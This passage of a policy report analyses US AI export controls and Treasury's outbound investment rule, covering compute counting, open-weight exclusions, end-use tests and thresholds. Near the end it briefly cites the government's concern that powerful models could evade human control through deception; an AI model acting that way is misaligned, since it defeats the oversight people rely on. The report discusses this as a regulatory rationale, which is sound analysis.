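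**Merged models.** A developer can combine two models by averaging their weights, which takes very little computation. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and makes two fine-tuned versions, using 1.5 × 10^25 operations for one and 2 × 10^25 for the other. Both versions are below the threshold, but the merged model's total is 1.05 × 10^26 if the count includes all the training behind it, with the shared pre-training counted once. This seems the most natural approach, but neither technical note mentions merging. Treasury told investors to add up component models but didn't explain how to count training the models share. If two fine-tuned versions took 10^24 operations each and share a base that took 5 × 10^24, the total is 7 × 10^24 with the base counted once and 1.2 × 10^25 with it counted twice. Only the second total is above 10^25, where Treasury's prohibition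 starts.

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts can take more computation than adjusting the weights. By the method in *Reuse your FLOPs*, a model with N weights uses about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to train on one. If the developer keeps one attempt in 16, generation takes 32N operations for every 6N of training, or 84 percent of the total.

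Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model, which starts at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, generates 8 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on half a trillion of them. Training takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations and generation takes 6.4 × 10^24. The total is 9.72 × 10^25 without generation and 1.036 × 10^26 with it.

The argument for the figure that includes generating the attempts is stronger. Technical Note 2 covers "all steps" of later training, and reinforcement learning cannot work without attempts, which are part of the training process and not a data set prepared beforehand. The argument for the other figure is that the attempts are also data generated by a version of the model itself. Under Technical Note 3, the operations used to generate data count only above the ten percent trigger, and training on the attempts makes up little more than 1 percent of this model's training operations. BIS gave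 no example confirming that generating the attempts counts.

Researchers also disagree on how to count operations in reinforcement learning. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares the model with a fixed earlier copy to stop it from changing too much. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 8 operations per parameter for each token under this method, while *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts the generation of attempts separately and arrives at 10. For PPO, an older method that trains a second model to predict the scores, *Neural Thickets* counts 14.

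The models that score the attempts raise a similar problem. *Thomson* includes the 32 chips that ran its scoring models during each reinforcement-learning stage. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 32 such chips would perform about 7.5 × 10^22 operations in a month, less than a thousandth of Commerce's threshold. Counting the training of a scoring model could add much more. If BIS had treated scores as synthetic data, a developer that relied heavily on a large closed model for scoring might have had to add that model's entire training compute to its own total.

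## How the diffusion rule treated open-weight models

Two notes to ECCN 4E091 contain its exclusions. Note 1 excludes published weights, along with closed models derived from them through limited further training. Note 2 excludes closed models trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best published model. (Both are separate from the technical notes on counting operations.)

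### What counted as published

The EAR already excluded published information before BIS wrote the diffusion rule. Technology or software is "published" once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online eCFR, includes library collections, unlimited distribution at open conferences and posting on a public website as examples. Note 1 begins "In accordance with § 734.7", so its exclusion of published weights only confirmed this general treatment.

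Section 734.7 keeps some published encryption software under export control, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make a gun. BIS could have made a similar exception for published model weights but did not.

A developer could therefore have posted the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations on a public website without a license. It could also have charged for them, since the definition includes subscriptions that anyone can buy. Sharing the weights only with 500 vetted researchers would not normally have been enough, because the public could not have obtained them.

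License terms can make it unclear whether a model's weights count as published. According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, some AI licenses restrict both use and redistribution. A ban on military use does not limit who may receive the weights, so they probably still count as published. A ban on redistribution, read literally, restricts further dissemination, which would leave the weights under control. But a library book counts as published even though copyright law limits copying, so BIS may not have meant to include every legal limit of this kind. In *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), WilmerHale told clients only that the exclusion would apply to "many" open-weight models.

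The definition also does not require the owner's consent. On a literal reading, weights that a thief posted online would also have fallen outside the control, which fits badly with BIS's aim of limiting the damage from leaks.

### The comparison with the best published model

BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert a closed model if a more powerful one was free to download. Note 2 therefore excludes a closed model if its developer used fewer operations than are needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. This report calls that threshold the Note 2 figure.

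To calculate it, an analyst first finds the most capable published model, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which are standard tests of what models can do. The analyst then estimates how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.

If the best published model took 4 × 10^26 operations, but published research showed how to get the same scores with 2 × 10^26, the Note 2 figure would be 2 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would then be excluded, although it is above the threshold in the entry's heading, while one trained with 3 × 10^26 would not be. If the figure were 5 × 10^25, Note 2 would have no effect, because the entry covers only models above 10^26.

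In the preamble, BIS described this as an exclusion for closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model, but the regulation compares models by training compute. Note 2 would therefore exclude a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations even if the developer's efficient secret methods made it better than every published model. A wasteful developer might use 3 × 10^26 operations on a model that is worse than the published one and still need a license. The first case is realistic, since BIS attributed part of the closed models' lead to proprietary techniques.

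Note 2 also provides that the figure "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Suppose that, two years later, better published methods can match the same model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Without this clause, the figure would fall from 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, and the closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would need a license. BIS included the clause to give exporters certainty. But a developer using the new methods could train with three times the compute needed to match the published model, get a much better one and still qualify for the exclusion.

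The figure could rise whenever someone published a more capable model, and Note 2 did not require that model to be American. A Chinese company that published a model with a Note 2 figure of 4 × 10^26 would have removed the controls on every closed American model trained with less compute.

BIS did not name the benchmarks or explain how to combine them, and these choices can change which model ranks first. Suppose one published model scores 80 in coding and 40 in biology, while another scores 65 and 60. The second has the higher average, 62.5 against 60, but if coding counts double, the first leads by about 67 to 63. An aggregate can also hide a dangerous specialty, since a closed model might be far better at biology than any published model and still be excluded because of its training compute. NTIA had warned, in discussing limits on publication, that restrictions based on specific benchmarks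 might miss some key risks.

To use the exclusion, an exporter could either classify its own model or send BIS a classification request. To classify its own model, it had to rely on published guidance from BIS or published technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (a government body that tested AI models) and the Department of Energy. Note 2 does not list the exporter's own benchmark results as a basis for classification, so until the agencies published something, the exporter had to ask BIS.

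### Closed models built on published ones

Companies often download a published model, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. Because the original training counts toward the total, even a little fine-tuning of a published model trained with 10^26 operations would produce weights that fit the heading of ECCN 4E091. BIS did not want to discourage this kind of fine-tuning, so Note 1 excludes the derived model unless the additional training exceeds 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever is higher.

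The fixed amount and the percentage are equal when the Note 2 figure is 10^26, because a quarter of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25. The limit is the fixed amount when the figure is lower and the percentage when it is higher. If the figure is 4 × 10^26, the limit is 10^26. A company could then add 9 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 4 × 10^26 and export the resulting weights without needing a license under ECCN 4E091. If it added 1.1 × 10^26, the entry would cover the weights.

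The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25 in the preamble. This discrepancy with the regulation matters only when the Note 2 figure is below 10^26, since the percentage otherwise sets the limit in both versions. For example, if the figure is 6 × 10^25 and a company adds 2.2 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 9 × 10^25, the total is 1.12 × 10^26. The regulation, which prevails, excludes the derived model, but the preamble does not.

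| Note 2 figure | Closed models trained from scratch need a license from | Limit on additional training (regulation) | Limit on additional training (preamble) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 10^27 | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

It is somewhat unclear what the 25 percent is a percentage of. The words "defined in Note 2" most naturally refer to the note about the best published model, which is the reading used in the table. But they could also refer to Technical Note 2, which defines training operations, and BIS based a similar 25 percent limit for validated end users on a model's original training. If the limit here is also based on original training, a company that started from a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could add only 5 × 10^25, even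 if the Note 2 figure was 4 × 10^26.

Companies would have found it hard to avoid the limit by splitting the training between them. If one company trained a published model for another 2 × 10^25 operations and privately passed the weights to a second company, which added the same amount, the total added to the published model would be 4 × 10^25 operations. The count would restart only if the first company published its version.

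### Why BIS spared open weights

BIS gave several reasons for not controlling open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best ones less powerful than the best closed models. It also found that, "for now", the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights without a license outweighed the risks. With open weights, small research groups could study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products that the leading AI developers lacked the expertise to make. BIS cited translation software, where many of the best applications came from small firms using open-weight models.

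BIS cited the NTIA report both for its decision not to require a license and for its promise to keep monitoring the risks. President Biden had ordered the report in his 2023 executive order on AI, and NTIA published it in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. NTIA assessed "marginal" risks and benefits, meaning those that newly published weights would add to what closed models, other technologies and already published weights made possible. It considered export controls on widely available weights but recommended against restricting their availability at that time.

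BIS was more confident than NTIA, its source, about the balance of risks and benefits. NTIA concluded that models were changing too fast to tell whether the marginal risks of open weights outweighed the benefits. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with preset thresholds and act if the risks grew.

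BIS also argued that open weights let governments and independent researchers assess a model's risks, but access does not guarantee that anyone does this well. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evaluation of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of the paper's own criteria, which are stricter than current practice, and most met none. The result still weakens the argument that publication by itself leads to adequate testing.

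### Whether publishing was a loophole

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an online essay, objects that the exclusion was so broad that it left only a narrow class of models under the new control. Any developer could escape the control by publishing its model's weights. BIS would probably have refused an American laboratory a license to send its weights to one company in São Paulo, but the laboratory could have published them for everyone in the world without a license. The terrorist group that BIS worried might steal the weights could then have downloaded them.

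Developers cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and users can share copies through peer-to-peer networks that no single company controls. This is a good reason not to regulate weights that are already public, but BIS could still have required a license before a laboratory first released a model's weights. NTIA itself wrote that restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open-weight model.

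A control on first release would have a different weakness, since foreign developers could publish equally capable models. In an article for Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. Cremean (2026), in a law journal article, similarly argues that regulators must consider how well a control on AI software limits its spread in foreign countries. How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. A license requirement would delay open access to a capability by only three months if foreign developers were three months behind, but a two-year lead would leave enough time to study the model and prepare defenses. NTIA recommended that the government track a related gap, the "policymaking runway" between a capability's appearance in closed models and its arrival in open ones.

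According to NTIA, stopping publication would also slow safety research, reduce scrutiny of advanced models and possibly drive investment and talent to countries with looser rules. Microsoft (2026) published an open letter arguing that American leadership depends on a strong, open ecosystem that reaches every sector, not on a single frontier model.

Restrictions on open model weights also face a constitutional objection. In a comment on the report, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, advised NTIA that the government might have to tailor any measures on open models to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech (CDT 2024). Other commenters compared model weights to open-source software, which some courts have protected as speech. BIS had a way to write such a restriction into the EAR, as the existing controls on published encryption software and gun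 files show, but those controls don't establish that a court would uphold one for model weights.

The case for leaving published weights uncontrolled was fairly strong in January 2025, when BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and a ban would have brought little immediate benefit. The case would have weakened if American developers had started publishing models well ahead of anything available abroad.

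Regulators could have allowed publication with conditions. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that they should face requirements to reduce risk. NTIA had recommended criteria for deciding which models should be tested before release. Note 1 did not require developers to test a model before publishing it, or even to notify BIS, so the agency might have learned of a dangerous release only after the weights were public.

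## How Treasury defined AI systems, their developers and their end uses

Unlike the diffusion rule, the outbound rule applies to developers of both open-weight and closed-weight models. It defines "AI system" to include almost any software that learns from data, but it restricts investment only in companies that develop such systems for certain purposes or with a large amount of training compute.

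### The definition of an AI system

The definition is in section 850.202 of the rule, whose full text appears in AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), an entry in an online database of AI laws. Paragraph (a) describes a "machine-based system" that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The system must do three things:

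1. It "uses data inputs to perceive real and virtual environments". The inputs can be camera images, but also text or sales records.
2. It "abstracts such perceptions into models through automated or algorithmic statistical analysis". This seems to leave out programs that only follow rules a programmer wrote by hand, such as a thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees.
3. It uses a model to make "a classification, prediction, recommendation, or decision".

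A spam filter and a program that estimates apartment prices from past sales both meet all three conditions. A chatbot also fits the definition because it writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, even though the definition does not mention generating text or images.

Paragraph (b) adds any "data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that operates at least partly by using such a system. A doorbell with a face-recognition chip is therefore an AI system, and so is an accounting program that sends some user questions to a chatbot.

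Treasury defined "AI system" by combining two definitions from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. It copied the wording into its own rule, so the order's later revocation did not affect the definition.

The US-China Business Council (2024), an association of American companies that do business in China, asked Treasury to delete paragraph (b). Other commenters pointed out that many technology companies do not develop AI but add AI they buy from others to existing products. One wanted an exclusion for medical systems. Treasury kept both paragraphs and replied that the breadth was intentional. In its view, a product that uses an AI model can advance a country's military or surveillance capabilities just as the model can, if it meets one of the rule's tests for end use or compute.

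Treasury relied on the meaning of "develop" and on those tests to exclude companies whose systems have only consumer or civilian uses and no possible consequences for national security. This approach stops a developer from escaping the rule by arguing that its product is not AI. But the definition rules out very few software companies, so an investor nearly always has to apply the later tests.

### What it means to develop a system

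For AI, the rule covers only companies that develop a system, while for supercomputers it also covers those that install, sell or produce them. The rule therefore covers the company that wrote a piece of AI targeting software, but it does not cover a Chinese distributor just for selling it.

Section 850.211 defines "develop" as engaging in "any stages prior to serial production". Its examples include design research, testing prototypes and "integration design". These terms suit factory goods better than software, but designing and training a model clearly qualify.

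Many companies build on models that others developed. Treasury's draft counted any "modification" as development, and one commenter asked it to exclude companies that modify, configure or test purchased technology for their own use. In the final rule, only a "substantive modification" counts. This includes changes that advance or repurpose a product's performance, function or capability, and changes to its security features, such as removing a model's safeguards. It does not include routine maintenance. Most fine-tuning probably qualifies, since developers fine-tune a model to make it better at something.

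Treasury also added a note about products that use a third party's model. The company that makes such a product develops an AI system only if it carries out development activities "with respect to" the model itself. For example, a travel app that sends users' questions to an unmodified chatbot is an AI system under paragraph (b), but its maker has not developed an AI system under the rule.

This answers the commenters' main worry but may leave a gap. Suppose a company writes target-identification software around an open-weight model and never changes the weights. If development requires a change to the model, a US fund could invest in the company even though its product is a military AI system. However, the note refers to all the activities in section 850.211, and fitting a model into a targeting system could count as one of them, integration design. Treasury would probably read the note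 that way for a weapons product, but the note's example is a company that removes a model's safeguards.

A company that substantively modifies a model also seems to have to count the compute used to train the original, because Treasury expects developers of systems "derived from" other systems to use the total. For example, a ten-person start-up in Shenzhen might download an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, fine-tune it to answer legal questions and sell subscriptions. Its own training may take only 10^21 operations, but the total would be above the 10^25 threshold for the prohibition.

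### The carve-out for internal use

Under Note 3, a company that customizes, configures or fine-tunes a third party's model "strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use" does not become subject to Treasury's rule "solely on that basis". The note gives "not for sale or licensing" as an example of non-commercial use. The exception covers both the prohibition and the notification requirement, and it applies for most end uses, regardless of the underlying model's compute.

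The exception is not available if the internal use is for:

- government intelligence, mass surveillance or a military end use
- digital forensics tools, which recover evidence from computers and phones
- penetration testing tools, which attack a computer system to find its weaknesses
- the control of robotic systems

Cybersecurity is not on this list, although it is an end use that ordinarily makes an investment notifiable. Treasury wrote Note 3 in response to commenters who had asked it to distinguish defensive AI systems from offensive ones. A Chinese bank can fine-tune a model it bought to detect intruders on its own network without becoming a covered foreign person. Treasury did not extend the same treatment to companies that sell defensive software.

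The law firm Pillsbury observed that Treasury had not defined the exact boundaries of "internal, non-commercial use". An assistant that only employees can see is easy to classify. A chatbot on a shop's website is harder, because the shop neither sells nor licenses it, but customers use it and it helps to sell goods. A fine-tuned model that a parent company shares with its subsidiaries is also hard to classify, because the note refers to the company's "own" use and the rule generally treats each company separately.

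Because the exception excludes robotics, it does not cover a company that fine-tunes a bought model to run robots in its own warehouse. Robot control would normally only make an investment in the company notifiable, but if the bought model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the compute test prohibits the investment. This follows from the wording, though Treasury may not have intended it for a company that never sells AI.

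### How a developer becomes a covered foreign person

Developing an AI system that meets one of the end-use or compute tests is a covered activity, and a Chinese company that "engages in" any amount of it becomes a covered foreign person. If three engineers at a toy manufacturer with 5,000 employees develop an AI system to control robots, an investment in the manufacturer is notifiable, even if the money is for a new line of dolls.

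Several commenters asked for a minimum level of activity below which the rule would not apply. Treasury refused, partly because American investors can help a small project in a new company grow quickly. It also saw no way to limit an investor's contacts and management advice to the harmless parts of a business. That argument is good for a start-up but weaker for the toy manufacturer, where the investor may never meet the three engineers.

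"Engages" is also in the present tense, so Treasury looks at what the company does at the time of the investment, and abandoned projects do not count. A company cannot avoid coverage by pausing a project while it raises money and then resuming it. A company that raises money from an American investor specifically to start a covered activity is covered as well.

The company must carry out the activity itself. Merely buying an AI system, or supplying parts or customer support to a developer, does not count. In an example from the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a wholly owned subsidiary that does no covered work is not a covered foreign person, even though its parent is.

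When a company only holds stakes in developers, Treasury adds up what those developers contribute to a key financial measure, such as net income, to see whether they account for more than half of the company's total. It leaves out any developer that contributes less than $50,000. In another of the FAQs' examples, a company gets 30 percent of its net income from one covered developer and 21 percent from a second, and the total of 51 percent makes it a covered foreign person. If the first developer instead accounted for 30 percent of the company's capital spending, Treasury would not add the two percentages, because one would be a share of capital spending and the other a share of net income.

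A covered foreign person can be based in the United States. If a Chinese citizen who is not a US permanent resident founds an AI company in California and owns at least half of it, the company counts as Chinese. One commenter objected that this could block American investment in American start-ups. Treasury kept the provision because of the owner's continuing ties to China. Founders who become US permanent residents no longer count as Chinese persons under the rule.

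### What an investor must know or find out

An investor who buys a stake in a Chinese developer has duties under the rule only if the investor knows the developer is a covered foreign person. Under section 850.216, knowledge means actual knowledge of a fact, awareness that it is highly probable, or "reason to know" it. Treasury can find that an investor had reason to know a fact if a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have uncovered it.

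When judging an investor's inquiry, Treasury considers what the investor asked, which contractual assurances it sought, and whether it looked for public and non-public information, including in commercial databases. Treasury also considers whether the investor avoided learning something or ignored warning signs, such as evasive answers. No single factor is decisive.

Venture investors told Treasury that they would often have to rely on answers they could not verify. Commenters also noted that much of the public information is not in English and that deals can close quickly. Some asked for a safe harbor, a set of steps that would protect any investor who took them. Others wanted Treasury to publish a list of covered companies or to consider only the information an investor already had.

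Treasury rejected all three ideas. It thought that a list would change often and miss companies, and that considering only information investors already had could encourage them to stay ignorant on purpose. It accepted that investors need not examine "all" public information and that facts about a foreign company can be difficult to obtain. Treasury said that a contractual assurance is not a safe harbor, but that it can indicate an investor had no reason to know of a problem if there were no warning signs or contrary information.

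An investor can often check a model's training compute with arithmetic. Suppose a founder in Hangzhou assures a fund that the company's model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, which would make the investment notifiable. But the company's technical report describes a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 1.26 × 10^25 operations, which would make the investment prohibited. A fund that relied on the founder's assurance without reading the report would have a weak defense, because the report was public.

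If a proper inquiry finds nothing, the investment is not a covered transaction, even if the company was secretly developing a targeting system. An investor who later gains actual knowledge of a fact that would have made the deal covered must notify Treasury within 30 days, whether the deal would have been notifiable or prohibited. Investors do not have to keep monitoring the company for changes in its business. But if an investor knows at the time of the deal that the company will very probably move into a covered activity, the rule applies from the start.

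When Treasury issued the rule, the maximum civil penalty for a violation was $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

### The prohibited end uses

Section 850.224(j) prohibits investment in developers of AI systems for three kinds of end use: military, government intelligence and mass surveillance. For military end uses, the rule lists these examples:

- targeting weapons and identifying targets
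- simulating combat
- controlling military vehicles or weapons
- making military decisions
- designing weapons, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones
- logistics and maintenance for combat systems

The category extends well beyond weapons that aim themselves. Under the last example, a model that predicts when a tank's engine will need new parts has a military end use. The list is not exhaustive, so a system for training pilots to fly combat missions could also qualify.

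For government intelligence and mass surveillance, the rule instead lists features that could contribute to such uses: image recognition, location tracking, "surreptitious listening devices" and the mining of text, audio or video. Commenters complained that the draft seemed to treat every system with one of these features as a surveillance system, although many ordinary commercial products have them. Treasury revised the notification provision to clarify that the features are only examples. Using image recognition to sort vacation pictures does not by itself make a photo app a surveillance tool.

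According to the FAQs, the word "government" in the phrase "government intelligence or mass-surveillance" applies only to intelligence, so surveillance for a private company can also count. The rule does not define mass surveillance or state how many people a system must monitor. A system that identifies everyone who enters any of a company's 300 shopping malls could well qualify, while one that recognizes the employees of a single office probably would not.

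### "Designed" and "intended"

The prohibition applies to an AI system that is "designed to be exclusively used for" one of these end uses or that the covered foreign person "intends to be used for" any of them. A system with many civilian uses is therefore covered if its developer also intends the army to use it.

The developer's intent is what counts. An American fund's hope that a mapping company will stay out of defense work makes no difference if the company plans to sell its system to the military. A customer's intent does not count by itself. If an army unit downloads a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to plan supply routes, the developer has not necessarily intended a military use. Repeated sales to the army would be strong evidence of that intent.

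Whether a system is "designed" for a particular use depends on the system itself and how the developer made it. Treasury declined to define the term beyond its ordinary meaning, but suggested looking at the developer's funding and customers, how much it customized the model, its test results and its training data. A vision model trained on pictures of armored vehicles and tested on how quickly it finds them was probably designed for military use. The FAQs cite discussions before the deal as evidence of intent. If the founder mentions military buyers in a meeting, the investor may have reason to know of the intended use.

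The notification provision uses a third phrase that makes these distinctions harder to apply. An investment is notifiable if the developer's system is "designed to be used for" a military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance end use but does not meet the stricter test for a prohibition. Treasury explained that this phrase refers to systems developed "in view of potential" use for these purposes. One possible example is a navigation system for rescue drones that its developer makes compatible with military radios in case the army becomes interested. If the developer plans to sell the system to the army, the investment is prohibited. The difference is so small that a cautious investor would treat most such cases as prohibited.

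Commenters warned that investors would struggle to tell "designed" from "exclusively designed". One proposed replacing "designed to be used" with "may be used" in the notification provision, which would have spared investors from judging design intent. But almost any capable language model may be used for military decision-making, so the change would have made investments in many ordinary companies notifiable. Treasury kept its wording and acknowledged that design intent is not always easy to determine, especially in new companies. It noted that investors sometimes don't need to determine intent, because the system's training compute already determines how the rule treats the investment.

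Treasury applies the end-use tests to each version of a system separately. If a company with a civilian crop-monitoring model starts developing a version for artillery units, the new version makes the company a covered foreign person.

### The notifiable end uses

Investments are also notifiable if the developer intends its AI system for any of four further uses, which section 850.217(d)(2) lists as:

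- "Cybersecurity applications"
- "Digital forensics tools"
- "Penetration testing tools"
- "The control of robotic systems"

This test depends only on whether the covered foreign person, or a joint venture with an American investor, intends the system for the use. The developer need not have designed it for that purpose. For example, a company that trains a general vision model and then decides to sell it for guiding factory robots meets the test.

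Robotics is probably the broadest of the four, because the rule does not define a robotic system or require any level of autonomy. Developers of surgical robots, self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners could all be covered. Commenters asked for exceptions for medical and automotive uses. Treasury considered excluding robots for direct patient care and those with less autonomy, but decided it needed information about investments in technology with both civilian and military uses. This reason is more persuasive for a duty to report than it would be for a ban, since the investor can still invest.

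One commenter wanted Treasury to return to an approach from its first outline and require notification only for systems designed exclusively for certain non-military uses. Treasury thought this was too narrow. A developer could then have avoided the requirement by adding one unrelated feature to a hacking tool.

An otherwise notifiable investment is prohibited if the covered foreign person is on one of several US government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of companies subject to special export restrictions. For example, an American fund could invest in one maker of robot vacuum cleaners and report the investment, but could not invest in a competitor on one of these lists that makes the same product.

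### The compute tiers

The compute tests apply to an AI system whatever its purpose:

- Investment in the developer is prohibited if the system was trained using more than 10^25 operations.
- It is also prohibited above 10^24 operations if the training used "primarily biological sequence data".
- It is notifiable above 10^23 operations if no prohibition applies.

All three thresholds use "greater than", so a system trained with exactly 10^25 operations is notifiable. Treasury chose the figures after looking at existing models and the thresholds in the 2023 executive order.

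Biological sequence data include the order of the bases in DNA and of the amino acids in proteins. The rule does not define "biological sequence data" or explain how to measure "primarily". Suppose a developer trains a model on 3 trillion tokens of text and 1 trillion tokens of protein sequences, passing through the text once and the protein data five times. The sequences make up a quarter of the data set but 62.5 percent of the tokens processed. If the training took 2 × 10^24 operations, investment in the developer is notifiable if "primarily" refers to the share of the data set, and may be prohibited if it refers to the share of tokens processed.

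Two commenters opposed a ban for biological models at this level. One preferred separate rules for biological data. The other argued that the link between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive and that Treasury would learn more about these models from notifications. Treasury nevertheless adopted the lower threshold for the prohibition.

The explanation published with the rule includes the compute used to combine several models into one system. The FAQs leave it out, but the difference is usually tiny.

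End use and compute are alternative routes into the rule. A system needs to meet only one test, and a prohibition on either route overrides a duty to notify on the other. For a system that does not rely mainly on biological data, and a developer that is not on a US government list, the tests combine as follows:

| Training compute | No listed end use | Intended for cybersecurity, forensics, penetration testing or robotics | Intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance |
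|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations or fewer | Not covered | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23, up to 10^25 | Notifiable | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| More than 10^25 | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A few commenters asked Treasury to drop the end-use tests for notifications and rely on compute, which involves less guesswork about motives. Treasury kept both kinds of test and refused to exempt whole sectors such as healthcare, education and agriculture. Another commenter wanted a licensing system for developers that could show they kept their AI away from military and intelligence users, along with a list of approved applications. Treasury replied that case-by-case review would take too much time and money, and that it would probably approve few of the deals the commenter had in mind. It also thought a list could not keep up with new applications.

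### Four companies classified

The following companies are invented. Each is based in China, is not on a US government list and wants to sell shares to an American venture fund that has made a proper inquiry.

Suppose a company with 12 employees trains a model to find armored vehicles in drone footage, using 5 × 10^20 operations, 1/200 of the lowest compute threshold. The investment is still prohibited because the system is designed exclusively to identify military targets. If the company had instead built the model to find lost hikers and intended it only for rescue teams, neither its compute nor its end use would bring the investment under the rule. If the company also intended the model to steer the drones, the investment would be notifiable, because a drone is most naturally read as a robotic system.

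**A general chatbot developer.** The second company has trained a chatbot for office work and homework help and has no listed end use in mind. Training took 5 × 10^24 operations, which is 50 times the notification threshold and half the prohibition threshold, so the fund can invest but must report the deal. The deal would be prohibited if the company's pitch to investors included a version that will scan the messages of millions of people for a police force, since the company would then be raising money to develop a mass-surveillance system. It would also be prohibited if the money were for a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations. Although the company has not yet trained that model, Treasury's rule covers raising capital from an American investor for the specific purpose of a covered activity.

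**A protein-model developer.** The third company used 2 × 10^24 operations to train a model almost entirely on protein sequences. It hopes to design new medicines and has no military customers. The investment is still prohibited, because the training compute is twice the threshold for biological models and the rule has no exception for medical research. If the company had used the same compute to train a general chatbot, and protein sequences were 5 percent of the training data by any measure, the investment would be notifiable rather than prohibited.

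The last company is a retailer with 400 supermarkets. It buys a model that another developer trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, then fine-tunes it to answer employees' questions about schedules, suppliers and store policies. The fine-tuning is probably a substantive modification, and counting the original training would put the system above the prohibition threshold. But the exception in Note 3 applies because the retailer adapted a third party's model strictly for internal use, so the fund can invest without reporting the deal. If the retailer starts licensing the assistant to other supermarket chains, it loses the exception and a new investment by the fund would be prohibited.

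## Why the agencies chose 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations

Treasury's first outline of the outbound rule, in August 2023, had no compute thresholds for AI. Treasury proposed several possible figures in its June 2024 draft and chose the final ones that October. Commerce adopted one figure, 10^26, the following January without publishing a draft. Treasury therefore left a record of the options it rejected and of what commenters wanted, but it explained its choices only briefly. Commerce explained its figure more fully but published no alternatives.

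### From end uses to compute

In its outline, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) planned to identify AI systems by end use alone. Investors would have had to notify Treasury if the Chinese company developed software "designed to be exclusively used" for purposes such as cybersecurity, robot control or facial recognition. Treasury had not decided whether to ban any AI investments, but it expected to limit any ban to software designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance uses. It also asked whether "primarily" would work better than "exclusively".

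In the same outline, Treasury was already using technical figures for hardware. It defined a supercomputer partly by a minimum speed of 10^17 operations per second at high precision, and some memory chips by their number of layers. For AI, Treasury only asked the public what "alternative frameworks" it should consider.

Some commenters recommended that the rules cover frontier models, the most advanced of their time, and define them by technical criteria. On October 30, 2023, before Treasury published its draft, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. These figures were to apply until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. The order did not ban such models or require a license for them.

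When Treasury explained its thresholds, it said it chose training compute as its measure "consistent with the AI Order", and it listed the order's figures among the factors it weighed for the prohibition. BIS's 10^26 threshold matches the order's general figure, so the order probably influenced it. But BIS did not mention that precedent when it explained the threshold, and quoted the order only for a description of model weights.

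### The alternatives in the June 2024 draft

For each threshold, the Treasury Department offered two or three figures in its draft and asked for comments on them:

| Threshold | Outline, August 2023 | Alternatives in the draft, June 2024 | Final rule, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | None | 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 | 10^23, the strictest |
| General prohibition | None | 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 | 10^25, the middle figure |
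| Prohibition for primarily biological data | None | 10^23 or 10^24 | 10^24, the less strict |

Treasury needed two general thresholds because President Biden's order on outbound investment told it to require notification of investments in technologies that "may contribute" to the national security threat and to ban investments in those that pose a "particularly acute" one. It therefore planned to set the notification threshold below the prohibition threshold. Six of the nine possible pairs of general thresholds met that condition. The strictest pair, 10^23 and 10^24 operations, would have banned investment in many more developers. The loosest, 10^25 and 10^26, would have left every general-purpose model at or below 10^25 operations outside the compute tests.

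In the draft, Treasury justified the general thresholds by the harm that powerful models could do. It feared that they could help someone make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks, or that they could evade human control through deception. These examples closely follow the 2023 AI order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Treasury added that powerful models could make military decisions faster and more accurate. It gave the same reasons for 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, so they support having a threshold but don't show which of the three to choose.

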